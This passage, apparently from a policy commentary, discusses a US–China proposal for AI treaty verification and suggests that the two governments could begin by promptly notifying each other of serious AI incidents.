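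Scher and colleagues deal with this by putting the US and Chinese governments in charge. That might appeal to both, but each would then help decide whether it or the other had broken the rules. The two governments could start with something smaller, such as promptly telling each other about serious AI incidents and answering follow-up questions. This would reveal much less than an inspection and would not require the agreement of the other 191 UN members.
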